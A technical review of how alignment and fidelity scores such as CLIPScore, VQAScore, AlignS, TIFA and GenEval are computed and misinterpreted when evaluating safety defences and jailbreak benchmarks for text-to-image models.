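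A defended model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on COCO captions. With the medium setting of SLD, CLIPScore fell only from 24.65 to 24.26, which suggests that the images still matched their captions. But FID rose from 17.04 to 26.57, so the images as a group had become less like the reference images. They may have become less realistic or less varied, and FID doesn't separate the two. SLD's strong setting has a lower FID than its medium one, so the figures are probably somewhat noisy. In other cases, FID improves while fidelity falls.

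### One score, two readings

A high alignment score is good when the prompt is benign, but when the prompt is harmful, it means the attacker got what they asked for.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *PATRONUS*, put both readings into a single training objective. Their defence is meant to make the model return an image with no recognisable content whenever a request is unsafe. Leaving out the part that simulates attackers who retrain the model, they minimise

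average S on unsafe prompts − λ · average S on benign prompts

where S is a score for the generated image and λ sets how much the benign prompts count. They present a CLIPScore as low as 16.5 on unsafe prompts as a success.

Zhao and colleagues mark a higher CLIPScore as better even when the prompts are harmful. These are some of Zhao and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the sexual prompts come from I2P and MACE is another erasure method:

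| Defence | Images rated safe, sexual prompts | CLIPScore, sexual prompts | CLIPScore, COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 26.70 | 24.65 |
| ESD | 90.7% | 24.79 | 23.41 |
| SLD, maximum setting | 91.8% | 21.77 | 22.83 |
| MACE | 92.0% | 16.62 | 22.28 |
| VALOR | 92.7% | 27.69 | 24.65 |

MACE's 16.62 is the lowest score in the third column. That makes it the worst if higher is better, but the best by the standard of Li, Pang and colleagues, who want an unsafe request to produce nothing. The other team wants a defence to keep whatever was harmless in the request.

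JailbreakDiffBench's AlignS metric uses GPT-4o to measure how well the images match the attacker's original prohibited prompts. For the PGJ attack, Jin and colleagues report an AlignS of 37.20% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 47.64% on SDXL. Unlike a higher score for ordinary prompt fidelity, SDXL's higher AlignS is a worse result, because it means the model gave the attacker more of what they wanted.

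AlignS also seems to be averaged over only the images that got past the filters. Ring-A-Bell got three images through on SDXL and has an AlignS of 46.67%, which is 1.4 out of 3, so GPT-4o apparently gave partial credit. A filter that blocked more prompts would therefore not necessarily lower AlignS.

All 400 prompts in this test ask for something prohibited, so the results can't show whether a defence leaves benign content intact. If AlignS fell after a developer added a defence, the defence may have removed only the forbidden content, or the generator may have stopped following prompts altogether. A generator that always returns a grey square would also have an AlignS of about zero. To tell the two cases apart, the tester has to compute AlignS on benign prompts, with and without the defence.

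Jin and colleagues use their benign prompts only to count how often prompt filters block them. That is enough to test a filter, which doesn't alter the pictures for the prompts it passes, but not to test concept erasure or a prompt rewriter, which can spoil a picture without blocking anything.

### When the defence rewrites the prompt

VALOR, Zhao and colleagues' own method, is one of the four rewriters that Lee and colleagues ran on ordinary captions. It checks the prompt for blocked words, similarity to known unsafe phrases, and combinations of place and activity that break social norms. If it finds a problem, a language model rewrites the prompt. If a safety checker then rejects the image, VALOR adds a suffix such as "in artistic illustration style, with safe and respectful composition" and generates another image. A tester could compare this new image with the user's prompt, the rewritten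 prompt, or the rewritten prompt with the suffix.

The choice of which prompt to compare the image with matters even for innocent requests. The list of blocked words in the paper's preprint, *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting* (2025), includes "knife" and "baby". Suppose a user asks for a knife beside a loaf of bread, the rewriter changes this to a loaf of bread on a rustic table, and the generator draws both perfectly. The image is faithful to the rewritten prompt but not to the user's, because it lacks the knife.

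For benign prompts, the image should be compared with what the user typed. If it were compared with the rewritten prompt, a rewriter that replaced every request with "a bowl of fruit" would get an excellent score, because generators are good at drawing fruit.

It is unclear which prompt Zhao and colleagues used. The preprint defines the score as

CLIPScore(I, C) = max(100 · cos(E_I, E_C), 0)

where E_I and E_C are CLIP's vectors for the image I and a "caption" C. The definition doesn't specify whether C is the user's prompt or the rewritten one. On COCO captions this hardly matters, because VALOR probably leaves most of them unchanged, as it did in Lee and colleagues' test. On the sexual prompts it matters a great deal. VALOR raised the share of safe images from 67.9% to 92.7%, and CLIPScore went up as well, from 26.70 to 27.69. If C is the user's prompt, then removing sexual content made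 the images match sexual prompts better, which would be surprising.

Another result supports the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of VALOR that rewrites every prompt, including the allowed ones, on their set of prompts about culturally sensitive places. It scored 25.84, compared with 25.11 for the undefended model. Rewriting prompts that didn't need it shouldn't normally bring the images closer to the original wording.

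But some of the increases could be real improvements. Image generators handle negation badly, so "naked running is forbidden", one of the paper's examples, may produce a naked runner. A rewrite that asks for a warning sign could come closer to what the user meant. On a set designed to include many such ambiguous prompts, CLIPScore rose with all four language models that the researchers tried as rewriters, on all four image generators. A higher score is therefore not proof that the researchers compared the images with the rewritten prompts.

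The results for culturally sensitive places are harder to interpret. In the main results, using DeepSeek as the rewriter on Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered CLIPScore from 25.23 to 23.36. In the test of VALOR's individual components, which reportedly used the same rewriter, generator and task, the full method raised it from 25.11 to 26.17. The undefended model's safety rate also differs, at 84.9% in one and 91.5% in the other, so the two tests may have used different prompts. Comparing images with the user's prompt in one test and the rewritten prompt in the other could also have reversed the result. Publishing scores against both prompts would resolve the discrepancy.

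The paper's text also gives 27.69 as VALOR's CLIPScore on benign prompts, but in the table that is the score for sexual prompts. The benign score is 24.65, the same as the undefended model's, so by this measure VALOR preserved fidelity on COCO captions but didn't improve it.

A similar ambiguity arises when an attacker rewrites the prompt. Jin and colleagues describe AlignS as the image's match with the prohibited prompt, but the equation in their supplementary material pairs the image with the adversarial prompt. This is probably a slip in the notation. If they had used the adversarial prompts, AlignS would measure how well the generator followed the attacker's wording rather than whether the attacker got the intended picture.

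### Requests with one forbidden element

Many requests mix benign and harmful content. If someone asks for a crowded night market with lanterns, food stalls and a graphic stabbing in the foreground, a filter that blocks the prompt or blacks out the image also removes the market. A local edit like the one in Disciplined Diffusion, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, should keep the lanterns and the stalls.

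The permitted part of each request is a better reference prompt than the full request or a rewritten prompt, neither of which works here. The tester writes down that part before running the defence. The alignment score then measures how much of it survives, and a separate judge checks that the stabbing is gone. A perfect result would lose points against the full request for the missing stabbing, and it could gain points against a rewritten prompt for leaving out the lanterns if the rewriter had left them out too.

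Without such a reference, scores against the full prompts can still suggest how much harmless content a defense removes. In the table above, ESD and MACE have almost the same share of safe images on the sexual prompts, but ESD lowers CLIPScore by 1.9 points and MACE by 10.1. Removing similar amounts of sexual content is unlikely to explain such different losses, so MACE probably removed much more harmless content. I2P prompts often contain plenty of it, since users wrote many of them as long descriptions of scenes and artistic styles. Some of the gap could also come from suggestive content that remained in ESD's images without triggering the safety checker.

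But the permitted part of a prompt isn't always obvious. Zhao and colleagues give the example of women pole dancing in a congress. They would accept the dance at a party, and a picture of a congress is harmless, so only the combination is a problem. A defence could move the dancers to a party, or keep the congress and have the women do something else, though neither image would satisfy someone who wanted political satire. Two testers could reasonably write different references for this prompt, and each reference would favour a different defence.

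### SafeText's comparison with the base model

*SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) compares the defended model's images with the base model's, which avoids having to choose a prompt to compare them with. The method retrains the text encoder so that the vectors for unsafe prompts move far from their original positions while those for safe prompts barely move. The aim is for both models to produce visually similar images from the same safe prompt and seed, which is a demanding standard.

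They tested this on 1,000 safe prompts from each of three sources: Civitai, where people share prompts for image generators; COCO; and Google's Conceptual Captions, a collection of image descriptions from the web. In the table, ESD is the best of the six other defences they tried, on both measures and all three sets:

| Safe prompts | SafeText LPIPS | SafeText FID | ESD LPIPS | ESD FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
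| Civitai | 0.207 | 32.4 | 0.510 | 55.8 |
| COCO | 0.218 | 28.4 | 0.502 | 47.2 |
| Conceptual Captions | 0.206 | 31.5 | 0.507 | 56.0 |

Hu and colleagues summarise their results as an LPIPS below 0.218 and an FID below 32.4, but these are the highest values in the table, so "at most" would be more accurate.

The results are good evidence that SafeText changes ordinary images much less than the other defences do. They are also indirect evidence about fidelity, because a nearly identical image keeps whatever the base model got right. But an LPIPS of about 0.2 doesn't rule out changes that matter. LPIPS averages over the whole image, so losing a small detail, such as the yellow beak in Yousaf and colleagues' example, would barely affect it. The reported figures are also averages over 1,000 prompts. An average of about 0.217 could mean a modest change to every image, or that 30% of the images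 scored 0.7 and the rest, at 0.01, hardly changed. Hu and colleagues report no score comparing the images with the prompts, so their test can't show whether the changed images still matched their prompts.

A high LPIPS doesn't prove that prompt fidelity has suffered. Hu and colleagues include Stable Diffusion 2.1 in their comparison as a version retrained on safe images. It has the highest LPIPS of all on COCO captions, at 0.640, which isn't surprising because a separately trained model draws a different picture from the same seed. ESD stayed closer to the base model's pictures, but in Zhao and colleagues' tests its CLIPScore, which measures how well images match their captions, was 23.41 on COCO, slightly below Stable Diffusion 2.1's 23.68.

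FID and LPIPS values are also hard to compare between papers because researchers use different reference images. ESD's FID on COCO captions is 47.2 in Hu and colleagues' test and 16.19 in Zhao and colleagues', although both tests applied ESD to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Hu and colleagues compare ESD's images with the base model's, whereas Zhao and colleagues' VALOR preprint describes FID as a comparison with real images. Small samples also tend to raise FID, and Hu and colleagues used only 1,000 prompts per set. SafeText's FID of 28.4 therefore doesn't mean that it did worse than VALOR, whose FID is 15.89.

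LPIPS has the same problem. In Zhao and colleagues' COCO results, even the undefended model has an LPIPS of 0.8413. That score would be zero if they had compared each image with the base model's image from the same seed, so the reference must be something else, perhaps the original COCO photograph. A caption about a bus beside a tall building doesn't specify the colour of the bus or the angle of the shot, so an image that matches the caption perfectly could still look very different from the photograph. All twelve models and settings in that comparison score between 0.829 and 0.856, a range too narrow to show much about how each defence affected benign images.

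## How CLIPScore, BLIP and AlignScore are computed, and where they disagree

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the undefended model had a CLIPScore of 24.65 on COCO captions. This score is not the percentage of the captions' content that appeared in the images. Alignment scores are calculated in several ways, each with its own scale, and some have confusingly similar names. How a score is calculated affects whether a drop is large and what sort of mistake could have caused it.

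### CLIPScore

The cosine in CLIPScore is 1 when CLIP's vectors for the image and the text point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, worked with vectors of 512 numbers, but two numbers are enough to show the calculation. If the image's vector is (3, 4) and the prompt's is (12, −5), their lengths are 5 and 13, and

cosine = (3 · 12 + 4 · (−5)) / (5 · 13) = 16 / 65 = 0.246

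Hessel and colleagues replace any negative cosine with zero and multiply by 2.5:

CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cosine, 0) = 0.615

They never saw a negative cosine, and the values generally lay between about 0 and 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to 0–1. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the upper limit as 2.5, but a score that high would require a cosine of 1.

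Tests of image generators usually multiply by 100 instead, which gives 24.6 for the same example. Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*, a documentation page for a software library, uses this scale. Eval-Learn's *CLIP Score* documents a tool for checking models after concept erasure. The tool multiplies the cosine by a scaling factor that CLIP learned during training. This factor is about 100 for OpenAI's standard models, so the result is close to 24.6.

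Dividing a score on the 100-point scale by 40 converts it to the original scale, but the two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of CLIP. Hessel and colleagues used ViT-B/32, while Lightning AI's default is the larger ViT-L/14, which produces different vectors for the same image and prompt. Hessel and colleagues also put "A photo depicts" in front of every text because this slightly improved agreement with people. Two papers that report scores of 27 and 25 may therefore have tested equally faithful generators.

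Real scores on the 100-point scale stay below 40 because the cosines are below 0.4. Li, Pang and colleagues reported a score of 16.5 even for images that their defence had stripped of recognisable content. If their CLIP version and prompts were comparable with Zhao and colleagues', an ordinary image and an unrecognisable one would be only about eight points apart. A one-point loss would then be about an eighth of that gap, although it looks like only 1%.

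Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to grade machine-written captions of real photographs, where it worked well. In one test, they paired a correct caption with a copy that had one noun phrase swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore gave the correct caption the higher score 87.2% of the time. In another test, which used pairs of human-written captions, its ranking matched people's 99.3% of the time when one caption was wrong, but only 56.5% of the time when both were correct and people preferred one. No other measure they tried exceeded about 65% on the pairs of correct captions. These results suggest that CLIPScore would detect an erasure method that started drawing bicycles instead of motorcycles, but may be less reliable for finer differences.

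### Three scores from BLIP

BLIP is a vision-language model from Salesforce. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) trained it on three tasks at once, and each task can produce an alignment score.

The contrastive part of BLIP works like CLIP. One encoder turns the image into a vector, another does the same for the text, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Neither encoder has access to the other's input, so each has to compress everything that might matter into a single vector.

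The matching head avoids that limitation. Here the text encoder has cross-attention layers that draw on the image while it processes the words. A final layer outputs two numbers, called logits, for "no match" and "match", and the softmax function turns them into a probability. If the logits are 0.2 and 2.1, then

P(match) = e^2.1 / (e^0.2 + e^2.1) = 8.17 / (1.22 + 8.17) = 0.87

The probability depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 1.9 here. It flattens out near 0 and 1, so the same change in that difference can shift the probability a lot or very little. If a defence reduces the difference from 6 to 4, the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.982, whereas a reduction from 1 to −1 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27. An average of these probabilities would therefore barely change when a defence damages images that started out as excellent matches.

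During training, Li and colleagues favoured mismatched pairs that the contrastive part scored as similar, so the matching head had to learn finer distinctions. But the head was still trained to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, so a probability of 0.87 doesn't mean that 87% of the prompt's details are present.

BLIP's third part, a decoder that writes text, can caption an image or, after further training, answer questions about it. A tester can ask whether the picture shows a beak and whether the beak is yellow, then record each answer as 1 or 0.

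The same image could therefore have a "BLIP score" of 0.4 as a cosine, 0.87 as a matching probability and 1 as an answer to a question. BLIP-2, a 2023 successor that connects an image encoder to a large language model, adds more ways to compute a score. Readers cannot interpret a number that a paper labels only "BLIP".

### VQAScore

VQAScore also uses question answering, but it asks about the whole prompt at once and keeps the probability of the answer. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, insert the prompt into a fixed question:

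VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no.")

A model that answers questions about images assigns a probability to every possible next word. Suppose it gives "Yes" 0.72, "No" 0.23 and all other words together 0.05. VQAScore is the probability of "Yes", 0.72. If the tester counted only "Yes" and "No", the score would be 0.72 / 0.95 = 0.76, so the tester also needs to report which calculation was used.

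The probability of a "yes" can be more informative than the answer itself, because a model may answer "yes" too often. Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, a popular open model, tended to answer "yes" to 80% of a set of questions whose correct answer was "no". Such a model might give a faithful image 0.95 and an unfaithful one 0.70, but a tally of answers would count both as passes.

VQAScore also has its own model, CLIP-FlanT5, trained to avoid a limitation of LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.5 processes the image before the question, so the question can't influence how it represents the image. In CLIP-FlanT5, the image and question influence each other. This improved the results, although VQAScore also did well with existing models.

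VQAScore can be computed with any model that answers questions about images, so the name alone doesn't identify a measurement. In *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) computed it with eleven recent models on GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 demanding prompts whose images people have rated. Its rank correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.46 to 0.72, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. A newer model wasn't always better, as Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.66 and its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 0.72.

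### AlignS and AlignScore

Ring-A-Bell's results suggest that GPT-4o gives partial credit when it computes JailbreakDiffBench's Align Score (AlignS). JailbreakDiffBench describes AlignS as a proportion of images, which implies a yes-or-no judgment for each image, but its formal definition allows each image any score between 0 and 1.

AlignS appears to be an average of scores in tenths over the images that passed the filters. For example, MMA's 58.42% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 11.1 divided by 19, the number of images that got through. Yes-or-no verdicts on all 400 prompts couldn't produce that figure, because they would always give a multiple of 0.25%. All 28 published values for four of the five attacks fit this pattern. SneakyPrompt's seven values don't, so its average may include other images. Readers also can't tell what earns partial credit, because Jin and colleagues' supplement, which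 is meant to show the instructions for several GPT-based checkers, doesn't list AlignS among them.

AlignScore, written as one word, is an unrelated measure that Zha and colleagues published in 2023. It estimates whether one text supports another, for example whether a news article supports each claim in its summary. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains the procedure. The software splits the supporting text into chunks of about 350 tokens and the claim into sentences. A language model trained on tasks such as fact checking and paraphrase detection then scores every sentence against every chunk. The final score is the average of each sentence's highest score.

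To use it on an image, a tester would first need a caption. Suppose the prompt is "A grey cat sleeps on a kitchen counter. Three tomatoes lie beside a knife." A captioning model describes the generated image as "a cat on a counter next to some tomatoes and a knife". The caption fits into a single chunk, so there is one comparison per sentence. If the first sentence gets 0.80 and the second gets 0.40, then

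AlignScore = (0.80 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.60

The image may match the prompt exactly, with a grey cat and three tomatoes. It lost points because the captioner didn't mention the colour or count the tomatoes. Conversely, if the generator had drawn the wrong number of tomatoes and the captioner had wrongly reported three, the mistake would not have lowered the score.

BLIP's captions can leave out a lot of detail. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the original web text for a photograph concerns a castle built in 1180, but BLIP's captioner produced "a large building with a lot of windows on it". In their experiments, a filter classed 19% to 25% of the captioner's output as noise, depending on the method used to select words. The model dates from 2022, and the automatic filter also makes mistakes. Newer captioners produce longer and more accurate descriptions, but even a good caption need not mention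 what is absent. For the prompt "an empty beach with no people", a caption such as "a sandy beach at sunset" is correct but gives AlignScore little information about whether the beach is empty.

The order of the texts also matters. To find omissions, the tester should use the caption as the supporting text and the prompt as the claim. If the two are reversed, an image that shows only the cat could get a nearly perfect score, because the prompt fully supports the caption "a cat on a counter".

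### BLIP and AlignS on the same attacks

JailbreakDiffBench reports a BLIP score and AlignS side by side. Both are supposed to measure how well the images match the original prohibited prompts, so attacks that do well on one should do well on the other. These are the averages over the seven generators that Jin and colleagues tabulate, along with the total number of images that passed the filters:

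| Attack | Images passed | BLIP | AlignS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 133 | 4.83 | 56.6% |
| PGJ | 1,426 | 5.08 | 42.2% |
| SneakyPrompt | 216 | 5.09 | 38.0% |
| DACA | 1,559 | 4.76 | 37.9% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 18 | 5.33 | 26.7% |

Ring-A-Bell ranks first on BLIP and last on AlignS. MMA ranks first on AlignS and second to last on BLIP. SneakyPrompt and DACA are nearly tied on AlignS but far apart on BLIP, given how little BLIP scores vary. Across all the individual results, BLIP ranges from 4.73 to 5.50 and AlignS from 6.67% to 67.50%.

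It is unclear whether 4.73 to 5.50 is a narrow range, because neither the paper nor its supplement explains the scale or names the BLIP variant. The values can't be plain cosines or probabilities, which never exceed 1. Raw logits are possible, but Ring-A-Bell's results make them less likely. Only two or three of its images passed on each generator, and all seven of its averages could come from individual scores with one decimal place, so the scores were probably rescaled or rounded. Multiplying a cosine or probability of about 0.5 by ten would give similar numbers, but so would other calculations.

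The small samples explain part of the disagreement. Ring-A-Bell's average AlignS is based on 18 images in total. On HunyuanDiT it is 6.67%, or 0.2 out of 3, and changing one image's score from 0 to 1 would raise it by 33 points. MMA's figures are based on 17 to 21 images per generator. All seven generators received prompts from the same set, so many of the 133 images probably share a prompt.

The attacks also got different prompts past the filters, so the averages cover different requests. MMA may have succeeded with prompts that are easy to draw, or that receive low BLIP scores whatever the image looks like. PGJ and DACA have far more images, and PGJ's match better by both measures. Within each of these two attacks, generators with a higher BLIP score also tend to have a higher AlignS, with correlations of 0.47 for PGJ and 0.38 for DACA. These correlations are weak and each is based on only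 seven generators, so they could easily be due to chance.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the attacks achieve high semantic similarity between the images and the original prompts, but their data don't support this well. Readers can't tell whether a BLIP score of 5 is high without knowing the scale, and four of the five attacks have an average AlignS below 50%. A better test of agreement would be to calculate both scores for every image, compare them within each prompt, and have people rate a sample of the images.

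### Agreement with human ratings

Ramos and colleagues published such a comparison for several alignment scores in October 2026. They used three collections of generated images that people had rated for how well they matched their prompts: 9,600 image-prompt pairs from GenAI-Bench, 800 from TIFA160 and 955 from RichHF-18K. The table shows rank correlations with the human ratings:

| Score | Model | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K |
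|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
| BLIP-2 cosine | BLIP-2 | 0.273 | 0.429 | 0.143 |
| VQAScore | CLIP-FlanT5 | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

DEPICT, the team's own measure, averages VQAScore with the results of separate questions about the prompt's details. The team had an interest in making DEPICT look good, and took the CLIPScore and BLIP-2 figures from earlier publications instead of recalculating them. But DEPICT's lead over VQAScore is small, and on two of the three collections it is within the margin of error. The much larger gap between CLIPScore and VQAScore doesn't involve DEPICT.

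CLIPScore's near-zero correlation on RichHF-18K may be partly due to the type of correlation used. It rises from 0.057 to 0.302 with another type, which is calculated after fitting a curve to the scores. VQAScore with Qwen3.5-27B is well above both figures.

Lin and colleagues, who invented VQAScore, had found the same order in 2024. In some of their tests, people had labelled each image as matching its prompt or not. The percentages here are how often a score would rank a random matching image above a random mismatching one, so guessing would give 50%. On images made from COCO captions, CLIPScore reached 63.7%, BLIP-2 70.7% and VQAScore 85.0%. On DrawBench, a set of harder prompts, CLIPScore reached 49.1% and VQAScore 85.3%. The COCO result is especially relevant because many papers on defences measure fidelity only by CLIPScore on COCO captions.

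There is less evidence about verdicts from GPT models, like the one in AlignS. Lin and colleagues tested two methods that used GPT-4 with vision to score images from TIFA160. These methods put about 64% of image pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 54.1% for CLIPScore, 57.5% for BLIP-2 and 71.2% for VQAScore. AlignS uses a later model, GPT-4o, and different instructions, so it could agree with people more or less often.

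Most of these comparisons mix images from different prompts. In a test of a defence, the base and defended models receive the same prompts, so a score needs to rank the better of two images for one prompt higher. Lin and colleagues' closest test to this used 100 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of users' choices between two images. CLIPScore was higher for the users' choice in 76 pairs, BLIP-2 in 80 and VQAScore in 84. With so few pairs, the differences could be due to chance, and users may have chosen the prettier image over the more faithful one. Still, CLIPScore did much better here than its low correlations suggest.

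Averaging over many images also reduces random error. Suppose CLIPScore is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points per image. Over 1,000 images, the error in the average shrinks to about 0.1 points, so the score could detect a general loss of half a point. This works only if errors are as likely to be too high as too low, and it doesn't help with mistakes that the score can't detect at all.

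A better score takes longer to compute, but usually less time than generating the images. Hessel and colleagues could score about 4,000 image-text pairs a minute with CLIPScore on a consumer graphics card, so 10,000 images would take two and a half minutes. Ramos and colleagues needed about 0.1 seconds per pair for VQAScore with Qwen3.5-27B, or roughly 17 minutes for 10,000 images, though on a far more powerful card.

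### Word order, counting and negation

Winoground tests whether a score responds to the order of words. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different arrangement. The text test requires the score to match each image with the right caption, and the image test requires it to match each caption with the right image. Lin and colleagues ran most of these tests, and Ramos and colleagues supplied the newer VQAScore results:

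| Score | Text test | Image test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIPScore | 27.8% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 43.3% | 21.3% | 17.5% |
| VQAScore, CLIP-FlanT5 | 60.0% | 57.5% | 46.0% |
| VQAScore, Qwen3.5-27B | 83.2% | 82.8% | 75.5% |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

CLIPScore does worse than random guessing on the image test. To see how this can happen, take the captions "a red cube on a blue sphere" and "a blue cube on a red sphere", with these invented scores:

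| | Red cube caption | Blue cube caption |
|---|---|---|
| Image of red cube | 28.1 | 28.0 |
| Image of blue cube | 25.0 | 25.2 |

Each image scores slightly higher with its own caption, so CLIPScore passes the text test. But the first image scores about three points higher than the second with either caption, so CLIPScore fails the image test. The captions contain the same words and have almost the same vector, so an irrelevant property, such as how clearly the objects stand out, determines which image scores higher.

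Testing a defence means comparing different images for the same prompt, so the image test is the closer match of the two. If a defended model put the colours on the wrong objects, CLIPScore might not fall, and it could even rise if the defended model's picture were clearer.

CLIP's training helps explain this. The model learned to tell each image's caption from the captions of other images, and knowing which objects are in the image is usually enough for that. It rarely had to choose between captions that differ only in word order, so there was little pressure to represent the difference.

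Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a CLIP text encoder, so the generator and CLIPScore can share this weakness. If the encoder gives two differently ordered prompts nearly the same vectors, the generator may draw the wrong arrangement, and CLIPScore may rate it as highly as the right one. VQAScore avoids most of this overlap because a language model processes the prompt.

Winoground is deliberately difficult. Ignoring word order would matter little for the COCO caption about a bus next to a tall building, because the other readings are absurd or mean nearly the same thing. CLIP's weakness with word order will therefore affect few of the prompts in an average over COCO captions. Errors are more likely on prompts that assign colours or actions to several objects, or that include numbers. The vases in Yousaf and colleagues' example were wrong in both colour and number. On the Winoground examples that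 require counting, CLIPScore got both tests right 7.8% of the time, compared with 54.9% for VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5.

Newer models have reduced these problems but not removed them. With Qwen3.5-27B, VQAScore's correlation with human ratings on GenAI-Bench was 0.69 for prompts that need only basic skills, such as recognising objects and their positions. It was 0.60 for counting, 0.53 for negation and lowest, at 0.50, for prompts that distinguish between similar things by their properties.

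In Lin and colleagues' tests on Winoground, CLIPScore got 0% of the negation examples right and VQAScore got 60%. There were probably only a handful of these examples, since every score in the category is a multiple of 20%. Ramos and colleagues used a far larger set, NegBench, in which a metric has to pick the right caption from four for each of 5,914 photographs, so guessing would score 25%. The captions include "a kitchen with no people". VQAScore with Qwen3.5-27B chose correctly 84.7% of the time, but CLIPScore wasn't tested.

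Some tests break the prompt into separate questions and treat "yes" as the right answer to all of them, which can still fail when the prompt contains a negation. For the prompt "a clown without a balloon", one question might be whether there is a balloon, and a faithful image would lose points for the correct answer, "no". On NegBench, this rule chose the right caption only 19.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

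DEPICT instead has the model answer each question twice, from the image and from the prompt alone, and calculates the probability that the answers agree:

agreement = P(yes | image) · P(yes | prompt) + P(no | image) · P(no | prompt)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.04 from the image and 0.05 from the prompt, with the rest going to "no", the agreement is 0.04 · 0.05 + 0.96 · 0.95 = 0.91. The old rule would have scored the image 0.04 on this question. With the new rule, accuracy on NegBench rose from 19.1% to 88.3%. The new rule can still fail because the same model supplies both answers. If the model associates clowns with balloons, it may answer "yes" both times, and an image with an unwanted balloon would score well.

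## Question-based tests and the losses that average scores miss

If a prompt asks for three vases and a defended model draws two, CLIPScore or VQAScore may fall a little, but neither score shows that the number of vases was the problem. TIFA and GenEval check the details of a prompt separately, so they can show whether a defence has damaged counting, colours or something else. Yousaf and colleagues used both to test eight published defences and found losses that earlier papers had overlooked or played down.

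### TIFA on one prompt

The method that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *TIFA* starts with the prompt alone. Take "three red vases on a table". A language model, GPT-3, receives 15 worked examples and then lists the elements of the new prompt, sorts them into categories and writes two questions about each. The result might look like this:

| Element | Category | Yes/no question | Multiple-choice question |
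|---|---|---|---|
| vases | object | Are there vases? | What is on the table? |
| three | counting | Are there three vases? | How many vases are there? |
| red | colour | Are the vases red? | What colour are the vases? |
| table | object | Is there a table? | What are the vases standing on? |
| on | spatial | Are the vases on the table? | Are the vases on or under the table? |

A second language model then answers the questions from the prompt's text alone. If its answer differs from GPT-3's, the question is probably bad, so the software drops it. Hu, Liu and colleagues checked 1,000 of the remaining questions and found seven unreasonable.

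Finally, a model that can process images uses the generated picture to answer the questions. The score is the share of correct answers. If the picture shows two red vases on a table, both counting questions get the wrong answer and the score is 8/10, or 80%.

The published benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. About half of the prompts are COCO captions, and the rest come from collections with more unusual requests. The categories range from 7,854 questions about objects to 911 about food and 69 about shape.

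On 800 images that people had rated, TIFA's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. But the model that answers TIFA's questions makes mistakes, and the best of the five that Hu, Liu and colleagues tried gave the same answer as people 84.5% of the time. Even the real photographs that the COCO captions describe don't get a perfect score, partly because some of the captions are wrong.

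### GenEval's object detector

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses an object detector instead of questions. Software creates its 553 prompts by filling six templates with random everyday objects, colours and numbers. No template combines a number with a colour, so checking the vases would take two prompts, "a photo of three vases" and "a photo of a red vase".

For the first prompt, the detector outlines every vase it finds with a confidence above 0.9, and the image passes only if it outlines exactly three. For the second, a confidence of 0.3 is enough. The software crops the picture to the vase and paints the background grey. CLIP then picks the best match from 11 colours, and the image passes only if it picks red. The other templates are for a single object, two objects, two objects in a given position, or two objects in different colours.

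Each image either passes or fails, so an image with two vases instead of three would get no credit on the counting prompt. Ghosh and colleagues generate four images per prompt, calculate the pass rate for each task and average the six rates.

The researchers compared GenEval's results with people's judgments of 1,200 images. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore reached 80% agreement when the researchers chose the best cut-off for each task, but on counting it was 22 points behind GenEval.

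### Eight defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Yousaf and colleagues compared the base model with eight earlier defences and their own, SAGE. They measured ASR on five sets of prompts, using NudeNet as the judge. Four sets came from published attacks (MMA, SneakyPrompt, Ring-A-Bell and P4D), and the fifth contained the sexual prompts from I2P. The average ASR gives each set equal weight, although the Ring-A-Bell set has only 107 prompts. They computed CLIPScore and FID on 10,000 images generated from COCO captions.

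| Model | Part changed | Average ASR | CLIPScore | FID | TIFA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 67.6% | 26.5 | 17.23 | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| SAGE | text encoder | 1.2% | 26.4 | 15.93 | 75.4 | 59.8 |
| RECE | U-Net | 18.1% | 26.0 | 17.51 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| SLD, medium | sampling | 59.8% | 25.5 | 21.85 | 73.9 | 58.4 |
| DES | text encoder | 1.0% | 25.5 | 16.23 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
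| STEREO | U-Net | 2.5% | 24.6 | 21.69 | 69.9 | 46.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 0.4% | 23.9 | 20.67 | 63.1 | 54.2 |
| MACE | U-Net | 7.4% | 23.8 | 24.87 | 62.6 | 36.2 |
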